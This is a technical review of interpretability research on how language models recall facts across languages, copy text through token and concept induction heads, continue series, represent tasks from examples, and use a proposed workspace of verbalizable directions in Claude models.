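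Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most errors happen before the model translates its answer from English. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, on facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to translate it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never became the top prediction.

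The two studies count errors differently. Wang and colleagues focused on facts that the model gets right in English, and their curves average over many errors, so they can hide cases where the answer never appeared. Lu and colleagues seem to have counted every error, so their larger group probably includes facts that the model can't recall in any language. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English, for the reasons given earlier, but that matters less for locating an error than for identifying which language the model works in.

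Lu and colleagues targeted the two kinds of error separately. For the late errors, they subtracted the model's average state on recall prompts from its average state on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. When the model had found the English answer, the share it translated correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. This suggests that the model can translate the answers but doesn't fully use that ability during recall.

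The earlier errors seem to begin when the model processes the relation. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the last position for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. The researchers averaged the model's state over many prompts that included five solved examples, then added this average at layer 3 when the model processed prompts without examples. This made both the relation word and the correct English answer appear more often.

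Together, the two repairs raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Fine-tuning worked better overall, and putting five examples in the prompt worked better than adding their average state. The repairs are still informative because the added vectors were averages over all ten relations and all the languages. Since they were the same for every question, they couldn't contain a specific answer such as "budismo", whereas the neuron activations that Naganna and colleagues copied between formats could have contained the answer. The model must therefore have been able to find the fact by some route that the Spanish prompt didn't sufficiently activate.

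### A fact that works in only one direction

Even within one language, a model may be able to recall a fact in only one direction. A model trained on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" usually cannot complete "Bob's wife is". Berglund and colleagues identified this failure, called the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a one-billion-parameter model. When trained only on the forward facts, the model had a success rate near zero on reversed questions.

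Reversing a fact means inverting the relation as well as swapping the names, so the usual description, that a model trained on "A is B" fails on "B is A", is slightly misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the trained fact as A R B and the reversed one as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, the inverse of "husband of" is "wife of". Swapping the names alone can produce a statement that doesn't follow from the original. A fair test also needs a unique answer, which "Buddhism is the main religion of" doesn't have.

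The three-step account may explain why the reversal is hard. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" can lead the early layers to enrich "Alice" with information about Bob, and the later heads to extract it. It doesn't require the model to enrich "Bob" with information about Alice, since "Bob" occurs only as the answer. If the model stored the marriage as a fact about two people, independent of the wording, it should be able to retrieve that fact from either name.

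Methods that edit a model's facts run into the same problem. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite particular weights, also suffer from the reversal curse. If an edit gives Alice a new husband, the model won't reliably name Alice as his wife. The paper links better behaviour to a bilinear representation of relations. In the simplest version, a relation is a matrix M and the score of a pair is

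score(a, b) = aᵀ M b = bᵀ Mᵀ a

where a and b are the vectors for the two people. Reading the same matrix in the other direction gives the inverse relation, so both questions can use one stored fact. A one-way map from a to b has no such built-in inverse.

The reversal curse seems avoidable in transformers. Researchers have reduced it by reordering parts of the training sentences, adding reversed examples or using a training objective that doesn't favour one direction. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words rather than always predict the next one, are also less prone to it. Ma and colleagues changed the training data and proved that, with their data, even a one-layer transformer can avoid the curse. However, the model they trained this way answered only 50% of reversed questions correctly, so the problem remained serious.

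A lookup can work across languages but only in one direction. The subject state for "Alemania" worked with an English request, but that request still went from country to capital. To compare the two limits, one could teach a model new facts in English, then ask the forward question in Spanish and the reversed question in English. If the model answered only the Spanish question correctly, direction would restrict access more than language does.

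### One store or one per language?

The repairs show that a model can have some facts even when a prompt fails to retrieve them. They don't show whether the facts it does recall in two languages come from the same place. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tests this more directly. It looked only at facts that a model recalled correctly in both languages and whose answers are written differently in each, which excludes answers like "Paris". The researchers identified the neurons important for a fact in one language and removed them while the model answered in the other.

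Removing neurons identified in another language consistently reduced recall more than removing neurons for a different fact. But removing neurons identified in the same language generally reduced it much more. So knowledge is partly shared, and how much is shared depended strongly on the pair of languages. As with the circuits for digits and number words, the gap probably makes the languages look more separate than they are, because some of the neurons identified for a Spanish prompt may only help to write "budismo".

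Training experiments give less support to a shared store. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text. In the strictest condition, the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and tested the model with wrong answers that were hard to rule out. Very little factual knowledge transferred from English to Persian in this condition.

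A single store could still produce this result. A model that has never seen a person's name in Persian may be unable to connect it to the English name, so it can't retrieve anything it has learned about that person. Keeping Persian training sentences that mention the person but not the fact would help show whether the model lacks the connection or the fact. If the model still failed after training on many such sentences, the case for separate stores would be much stronger.

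The amount of training data in each language also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall facts that appear often in training, and that this holds within individual languages, not only English. In Russian, recall was near-perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. This is consistent with models learning facts separately in each language, but training on Russian text could also strengthen the link between a Russian question and a shared representation of the fact.

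Other recent work suggests that models can have trouble accessing facts they have learned. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that going through other languages helps models recall facts that an ordinary question misses, even on a benchmark where Wikipedia covered every fact in all the languages tested. This shows that the model has the fact, but going through English could be reaching a separate English copy. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reinforcement-learning method that pools rewards across languages. The models showed less internal language specialisation afterwards, so the degree of sharing may depend on training as well as architecture.

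Taken together, the evidence favours a different answer for each step:

| Step | Most likely arrangement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching the subject | A partly shared store, which each language reaches through its own names | Moderate |
| Passing on the relation | A shared representation that some languages activate too weakly | Fairly high |
| Extracting the attribute | Mostly shared, perhaps with different components for some languages | Low to moderate |
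| Writing the answer | Separate for each language | High |

The relation is the part of a factual lookup that most clearly uses a shared representation. In the models that Fierro et al. and Lu et al. studied, the relation's representation reaches the last token position in the middle layers, and changing it there changes which fact the model retrieves, even when the subject is in another language.

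The subject is harder to classify, because enrichment starts in the early layers. The model might link "Tailandia" to Buddhism before it forms any representation shared with "Thailand", in which case the middle layers would contain the results of two separate lookups, one for each name. One could test this by copying the state at "Thailand", one layer at a time, into a Spanish question about another country. At a very early layer, the copied state would contain little more than the English name, so if the model could still answer "budismo", it would be using whatever it had stored under that name.

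## Do copying and pattern completion depend on meaning?

A person can copy random letters without understanding them, and so can a language model. Given "plum seven grey fork plum", a model tends to predict "seven" next, even though the words are unrelated. Copying is therefore a good place to look for a bypass, because we know what a solution that doesn't use meaning would look like.

Series such as "Monday, Tuesday" and patterns such as "hot: cold, big:" are harder to classify. Completing them requires information about days or opposites, but the model could store that information separately for each format.

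### How a model copies

Transformers can copy with induction heads, which work in two steps. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. The state at "seven" then encodes that "plum" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "plum" gives most of its weight to positions that followed an earlier "plum". The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to

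exp( match(token at i, token at j − 1) )

If "seven" gets a match score of 6 and the other four positions get 0, "seven" receives 99% of the attention weight. The head then copies "seven" to the last position and raises its logit, and none of these steps requires the tokens to mean anything.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, beyond copying, account for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. They measured this ability by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads emerge abruptly during training and that longer contexts delay this.

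Models depend on induction heads to predict arbitrary sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models while they predicted synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

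### Copying words and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time would have trouble with translation, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the already known kind, which copies single tokens, token induction heads.

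The name of their model comes from research on reading. Some psychologists think people read by two parallel routes, one that converts letters into sounds and one that goes directly from a whole word to its meaning. Damage to the letter route can cause deep dyslexia. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he evidently still had access to the words' meanings.

To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a list of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same list again. At the end of the second list, the model should start writing "waxwing". The researchers patched one head's output at that point into a run in which the first half of the prompt contained other tokens. They then measured the effect one step later, when the model had already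 received the "w":

concept score = average of [ P("ax" with the patch) − P("ax" without it) ]

A head that copies only the next token would raise "w", not "ax", so if the patch raises "ax", the head was probably already carrying the whole word. For token heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token. They found that some heads copy several random tokens at once, but the largest effects of these heads were at least three times smaller than those for words and names.

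The two rankings had little overlap, and the heads attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Attending to "ane" makes sense if the model gathers the meaning of a word at its last token, as Geva and colleagues found for the subjects of factual statements.

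Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages. The model had to complete a list of ten words that matched an earlier list, for example as translations or exact copies. Llama-2-7B gave the clearest results:

| Task | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
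| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Writing English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |

This is the cross-over pattern expected from two separate circuits. It is also the most direct evidence of a route that avoids meaning, because the model can copy nonsense without the heads that transport meanings. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, since each route can copy them alone.

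A model without its token heads often paraphrases text it is asked to copy. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to copy a long literary sentence after ablating the 32 highest-ranked token heads, about 3% of its attention heads. The model kept most of the content but wrote "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines" and moved several phrases. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a single line that does the same thing. The other three models got the code wrong, so the paraphrases are not always accurate.

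The exact wording of the copied text seems to depend on token identity, because synonyms became common only after the researchers removed the token heads. If meaning determined the copied word, we would expect synonyms in the intact model too. However, the researchers removed heads and not the shared representation itself. Token heads copy from a state that also contains information about meaning, so they might transmit some of that too.

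The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also harmed translations, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words, which token heads may help translate.

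The concept heads seem to use a shared representation. When the researchers patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. This fits the language-neutral concepts that Dumas and colleagues found. So a model can copy the same text with or without using its meaning, and whether it needs the meaning depends on whether the output has to match the exact tokens or only what they mean.

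### What comes after Monday?

To continue the series "Monday, Tuesday", a model must use the order of the days, because the next word isn't in the prompt to be copied. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found single attention heads that turn a member of a series into the next one. They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

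They identified these heads from the model's weights, without a full prompt. They passed the embedding of "Monday" through the first MLP block, one attention head and the output matrix, skipping everything else:

scores = O · V · MLP₁(embedding of "Monday")

Here V is the transformation that the head applies to whatever it copies, and O is the output matrix. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets the highest score of all the days. A successor head is one that passes the test for more than half the tokens from eight series, including digits, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters.

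One head can serve all these series because the model represents their members in a similar way. Gould and colleagues studied Pythia-1.4B and proposed that, after the first MLP block,

state("February") ≈ position(2) + series(month)

They learned two projections that separate these parts, then combined the position from one token with the series from another. The combined state decoded to the correct token for every pair they had kept out of training. The method also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. Combining the position of "IV" with the series of "Monday" gave "Thursday", and with the series of "January" it gave "April". The method failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet.

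The successor head did not always increment the recombined states correctly, so the projections probably miss something in the real states that the head uses.

Gould and colleagues also found features for the last digit of a token's position in its series. The feature for 2 appears in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A probe trained on digits to recover this last digit was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other series. They could also change a token's position by swapping features. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth".

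Such swaps worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29, counting only swaps to a larger last digit. Swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head is generally biased towards later members. The swaps did not work at all for days or letters. The representation of position is therefore shared, but the last-digit features capture only part of it.

These heads aren't format-specific but may still bypass the semantic hub. The shared position exists after the first MLP block, long before the middle layers, and the path that Gould and colleagues tested skips all the blocks in between. However, the head they studied is in layer 12 of 24, so on an actual prompt it also receives whatever the earlier layers have added and may use some of it. Ablating the position information that those layers add, while leaving the output of the first MLP block intact, would show whether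 the short path is enough.

### Shared circuits for series

A successor head can't continue a series alone, because the model must first recognise that there is a series and find its latest member. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the whole circuit in GPT-2 small. They put each series inside ordinary sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." They wrote equivalent prompts with digits and number words, and made corrupted versions by replacing the members with random ones of a similar type.

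The researchers removed components one at a time for as long as the rest kept 80% of the model's performance, measured as the logit of the next member of the series minus the logit of the last one given. The three resulting circuits shared several important heads. They then repeated the search in Llama-2-7B, using series without any sentences.

| Model | Head | Apparent role | Loss on digits | Loss on number words | Loss on months |
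|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Layer 4, head 4 | Detects neighbouring members in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | Layer 7, head 11 | Brings recent members to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-2 small | Layer 9, head 1 | Promotes the next member | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 5, head 25 | Detects neighbouring members in order | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 20, head 17 | Promotes the next member | 57% | 40% | 27% |

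The roles are more informative than the overlap alone. In a prompt with the months in order and the digits shuffled, GPT-2's layer-4 head linked the months to one another but not the digits, so it responds to order and not just to the type of token. Llama-2's layer-5 head behaves the same way.

However, successor heads may not do most of the incrementing. In GPT-2, ablating the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on all three series. The logit lens usually showed the right answer only after that block. Lan and colleagues suspect that the successor head in the same layer merely strengthens the result or acts as a backup. They didn't examine the block's individual neurons, so they can't say whether digits and months use the same ones.

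Ablating the heads from any of the three Llama-2 circuits also made the model fail on at least 96% of series with larger steps, such as "2 4 6", and on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads caused failures in 20% to 33% of the sums. Lan and colleagues conclude that series and arithmetic share circuits.

This conclusion is plausible but probably too strong. The random sets excluded the heads common to all three circuits, so the comparison doesn't distinguish heads that handle numbers from heads the model needs for almost any short prompt. Testing the same ablations on questions that don't involve order or quantity, such as naming the colour of grass, would help. The three series are also only analogous, since "March", unlike "three", is not another way to write 3.

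### Learning a task from examples

In a few-shot prompt, the model gets several solved examples but no instruction. From "hot: cold, big:" it must infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry the inferred task to the last position, and that their combined output can signal the task in other prompts.

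They first averaged each head's output over many antonym prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that "hot" might go with "small", and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

effect of a head = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and chose the heads with the largest averages, which in GPT-J meant ten of the 448 heads. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

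To test it, Todd and colleagues gave the model a single word without examples and added the function vector to the state at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama-2 model. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten good examples.

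The vector is an average over prompts about other words, so it can't contain the answer. The model has to combine "give the opposite" with the new word. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that later layers still have to carry out the task.

Function vectors work in quite different contexts. With the antonym vector, GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x 61.1% of the time, compared with never without it. Across 20 other prompt layouts, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. These results suggest that a function vector may represent a task independently of format, although the 20 layouts differed only in their prefixes and in how they separated questions from answers.

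### Does the task signal change with the format?

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested a larger change. They gave two Llama-3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models seven tasks, including antonyms, in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. For the same task, the function vector from word pairs was nearly orthogonal to the one from multiple-choice questions.

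The researchers then looked for heads that do represent the task independently of format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and scored how closely the similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs with the same task and 0 for all other pairs. A high score means the head responds similarly to antonym prompts in every format and differently to prompts for other tasks. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector.

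In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads that represent a task abstractly are different from those that drive the answer. However, two random sets of 20 heads would also have almost none in common. The top 100 of each kind had 28 in common in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance. In the 70B model, they had 6 in common, compared with 2 expected by chance. The two groups are therefore largely different, but a head that represents the task abstractly is still more likely than average to help drive the answer.

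The near-orthogonality is also less decisive than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Suppose each vector of length 1 is the sum of a format part p and a task part q at right angles to each other, and that different formats and different tasks are also at right angles. Then

similarity(same format, different task) = |p|² = 0.9

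similarity(different format, same task) = |q|² = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

So even if the task part were identical in every format, the vectors would look almost orthogonal, because the format part is much larger.

Steering experiments give a clearer picture of what the vectors contain. Each prompt contained three examples of one task, such as antonyms, and two of English–French translation, followed by a new word. The models tended to continue with the translation. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format:

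| Source of the vector | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of "sucré" (sweet), 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector from French examples transferred the idea of an opposite, but also pushed the model towards French. Vectors from Spanish examples produced almost the same push towards French, so they seem to encode something like "answer in a foreign language" rather than a particular language. Concept vectors had a more consistent effect across formats, though their gains were usually smaller than those of function vectors from a matching format.

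Concept vectors also did almost nothing when the prompt had no examples. They can strengthen a task that the model has already detected but apparently can't trigger one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the task and pass it to the function heads, which carry it out, or that they might be a separate backup that normally contributes little.

If the backup explanation is right, few-shot completion mostly bypasses the most abstract representation of the task. The function heads would still work across formats, although the signals they send depend on the format. Patching activations from one format into another identified the same heads again.

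### Do the concept heads matter after all?

A more recent study, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), found that removing concept heads does harm performance. The researchers gave 17 models abstract patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". The concept here is the pattern AAABAAA, and the words' meanings are irrelevant. The researchers ranked the heads in both ways for this task, then set them to zero, starting with the highest-ranked.

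Removing function heads lowered accuracy the most. The effect was largest with 12.5% of heads removed, when accuracy was on average 42.6 percentage points lower than after removing the same number of random heads. For concept heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points, with 19.5% of heads removed. Removing concept heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in all 17 models.

This makes it unlikely that concept heads are just an unused backup, at least for abstract patterns. It is consistent with the earlier patching results, because a head that detects a pattern could be necessary for the task without being sufficient to start it alone.

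The damage could still come from heads in both groups. By the time the researchers had removed nearly a fifth of all heads in order of concept score, they had probably removed many function heads too. If they ablated only the concept heads with low function scores, any remaining damage would be much better evidence that the model uses the abstract representation.

Pinier and colleagues also show that performance can fall even when a representation stays intact. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated elements lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of the later concept heads. Those 130 heads must therefore contribute to the answer in some way that doesn't depend on forming the abstract pattern.

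### Examples, instructions and pictures

A model can also learn a task from an instruction, such as "Give the opposite of each word". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with examples and found that the two lead to different causal representations of the task. Opiełka and colleagues take this as a further sign that in-context learning may consist of several separate mechanisms.

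Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They report that vision-language models map a task to a shared vector whether it is presented in text or images, and through examples or instructions. A vector taken from one medium can trigger the right task in the other. In these cross-modal cases, inserting the vector worked better than putting the full task information in the prompt. Vectors from a text-only model also worked in the vision-language model built from it.

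These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because vectors don't have to be identical to transfer. A vector from text can trigger a task on an image if the two formats share enough of the task signal, even if the rest of the vector differs. The French antonym vector, for example, transferred the task along with an unwanted language. Transfer also doesn't show that the model would have used the same vector if given the task as images. To test that, one could remove the directions shared by text and image vectors during an ordinary image task and check whether performance falls.

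In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) studied few-shot arithmetic in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-12B. They found that consistent formatting in the examples guides the models more than correct sums do.

This could mean that the models follow surface patterns without regard to meaning, but it could also be because the question itself specifies the task. In "44 + 22 =", the plus sign already calls for addition, so the examples add little except how to write the answer. Correct examples matter far more when they are the only clue to the task. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in their few-shot prompts, GPT-J solved only 39.1% of the questions it had answered correctly with intact examples.

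An addition task with no plus sign would separate the two explanations. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025) used such tasks, in which the model must infer from examples that it should add a constant, and traced the ability to a few attention heads. If consistent formatting still mattered more than correct answers in such a task, the case that models rely on surface patterns would be much stronger.

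## What is a shared representation still needed for?

Even if a few neurons can turn "2 + 5 =" into "7" without a shared representation, other parts of the model still have to detect that the prompt calls for addition, and supply the two numbers if they are written in an unfamiliar form. If the question has a second step, the model must then use the 7, and it may have to give the answer as "seven" or "siete". A shared representation would make all of this easier, because one component could write a value once and many others could use it.

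The evidence is already good for recognising the operation. When Cheng and colleagues copied the operation from one story into another, the model applied it to the second story's numbers. For the other jobs, the most extensive evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain processes run separately, and that information becomes available for reasoning and report when it enters a small workspace that many of them can read. The researchers look for something with the same function in language models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

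### A space of words the model could say

The proposed workspace consists of directions linked to words that the model might say later. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the state at one position changes the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

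They then read a state h with

lens(h) = softmax(O · norm(J h))

where O is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Without J, this would be the logit lens. J corrects for the change in coordinates between a middle layer and the last one, and averaging separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever a state happens to do in one prompt.

Each row of O J is the direction for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could reproduce any state. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's real states.

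Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's actual depth. The workspace runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92. The lens gives mostly noise before that band and mostly shows the next token after it.

Their main intervention swaps a state's coordinates for two words. If a state has a coordinate of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

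### Passing a result to the next step

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital. Anthropic tested this in its earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing the features for Texas with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so the second step used the result of the first. The researchers also traced a shortcut alongside this two-step route, a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

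Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 two-step questions. Swapping the intermediate word produced the answer that fits the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures could come from shortcuts or from intermediates that the lens captures badly, since it has directions only for single tokens.

Swapping the intermediate, such as "Texas", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, such as "Austin". If the direction for "Texas" already contained some "Austin", and the swap only transplanted an answer, both swaps would work at the same depth. The repair experiments with word problems lacked this kind of control.

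The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation in two and swapped each part separately in 90 questions:

| Part swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-space part, about 10–15% of the variance | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

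The larger part therefore affects the answer mainly by changing the smaller one. This is strong evidence that the model uses the J-space to pass on an intermediate result.

A model also has to compute an intermediate result early enough to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) examined questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models tended to identify John Lennon in early layers and start retrieving his spouse's name only later, when the remaining layers might no longer contain the necessary knowledge. The researchers copied later states back into earlier layers, much as others later did with images. In some models, more than half of the wrong answers could be corrected by at least one such copy. Counting the best of many attempts overstates what any single copy could do, but the result suggests that some failures occur because the model identifies the intermediate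 result too late.

Sums can also have several steps. When Opus 4.5 computed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the calculation depended on these depths. So the result of an addition can enter the J-space even if the neurons that added the numbers took their input from outside it. A single sum doesn't have to pass its result to a later step, so a bypass is easiest there.

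### One value for many operations

If the J-space delivers inputs in a common format, the same swap should work for whatever operation comes next. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with four kinds of input and four questions about each. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent.

At normal strength, 76 of the 192 swaps gave the intended answer, including 42 of the 48 country swaps but none of the 48 number-word swaps. The success rates for months and animals were in between. At double strength, 101 of the 192 swaps gave the intended answer.

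The result for number words is the most relevant to simple sums, and Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for it. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or its representation of small integers may not line up with the directions for the number words. The second explanation is plausible because Juan and colleagues needed 22 directions to control a number in Gemma, and those directions differed between text and images, so swapping one word's direction for another's could easily miss most of the number's representation.

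### Using information without reporting it

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never mentioned which language it was in. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the words of the question that went with it:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
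| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence was inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared about equally often in the lens readings for every type of task. It affected the answer only when the model had to report the language or use it for something else. So the model seems to bypass this representation when it only has to continue the text.

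This argument is incomplete, though, because the researchers altered only the question. The model could still have used J-space content at the words of the passage.

An experiment on line lengths closes this gap because the researchers changed the J-space at every position. The model was given text with lines of similar width. When it continued the text, it broke the line at about the right column, although no number words or digits appeared in the lens readings. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the same change moved the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, its answer changed from F to S.

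The model has the line length in some form and can use it for a routine decision without the J-space. It seems to need the J-space to report the number or do something further with it. A narrow sum may work the same way, with a direct route to the next token and a second representation that the model forms when the task requires one. The line-length result shows that such an arrangement exists, but it can't establish that sums work this way.

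Even reporting a concept depends on the J-space more at some depths than at others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 descriptions, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing the direction in the late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

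### Which tasks survive without the J-space

To suppress the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active directions at each position and removed the state's component along each of them, over a band of layers. They spared the words that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

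| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with the widest band of layers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Performance well below that of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
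| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | Grade-school maths, which was much more robust with written steps than without them |

The maths result fits the idea that the J-space passes on intermediate results, because the model doesn't have to hold a result internally once it has written it down. The cipher result could mean that the J-space helps with unfamiliar input formats. But summaries of ordinary text also got worse, so the damage may affect how the model composes an answer rather than how it reads the question.

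The evidence on factual recall is the most confusing. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts. Yet performance on trivia fell sharply, and swapping "France" for "China" changed answers to simple questions about capitals.

Part of the explanation may be that trivia questions often describe their subject without naming it, so the model must first identify the subject. Multiple-choice questions are easier in another way, since the model only has to recognise the right answer. The country swaps could also have their effect because they replace information instead of only removing it. If "France" is removed from the J-space, a direct route from the word in the prompt may still lead to Paris. If "China" replaces it, the two routes lead to different answers, and the J-space route could override the direct one. In that case the J-space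 would be sufficient to determine the answer but not necessary for it. Testing both interventions on the same prompts would show whether this is right.

The surviving tasks might also have used J-space content that the ablation missed. The ablation removed ten directions, while about 25 are typically active at once, and it couldn't target concepts without a single-token name. It also didn't affect the first third of the model, where the lens finds little. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a limitation of the lens rather than a property of those layers.

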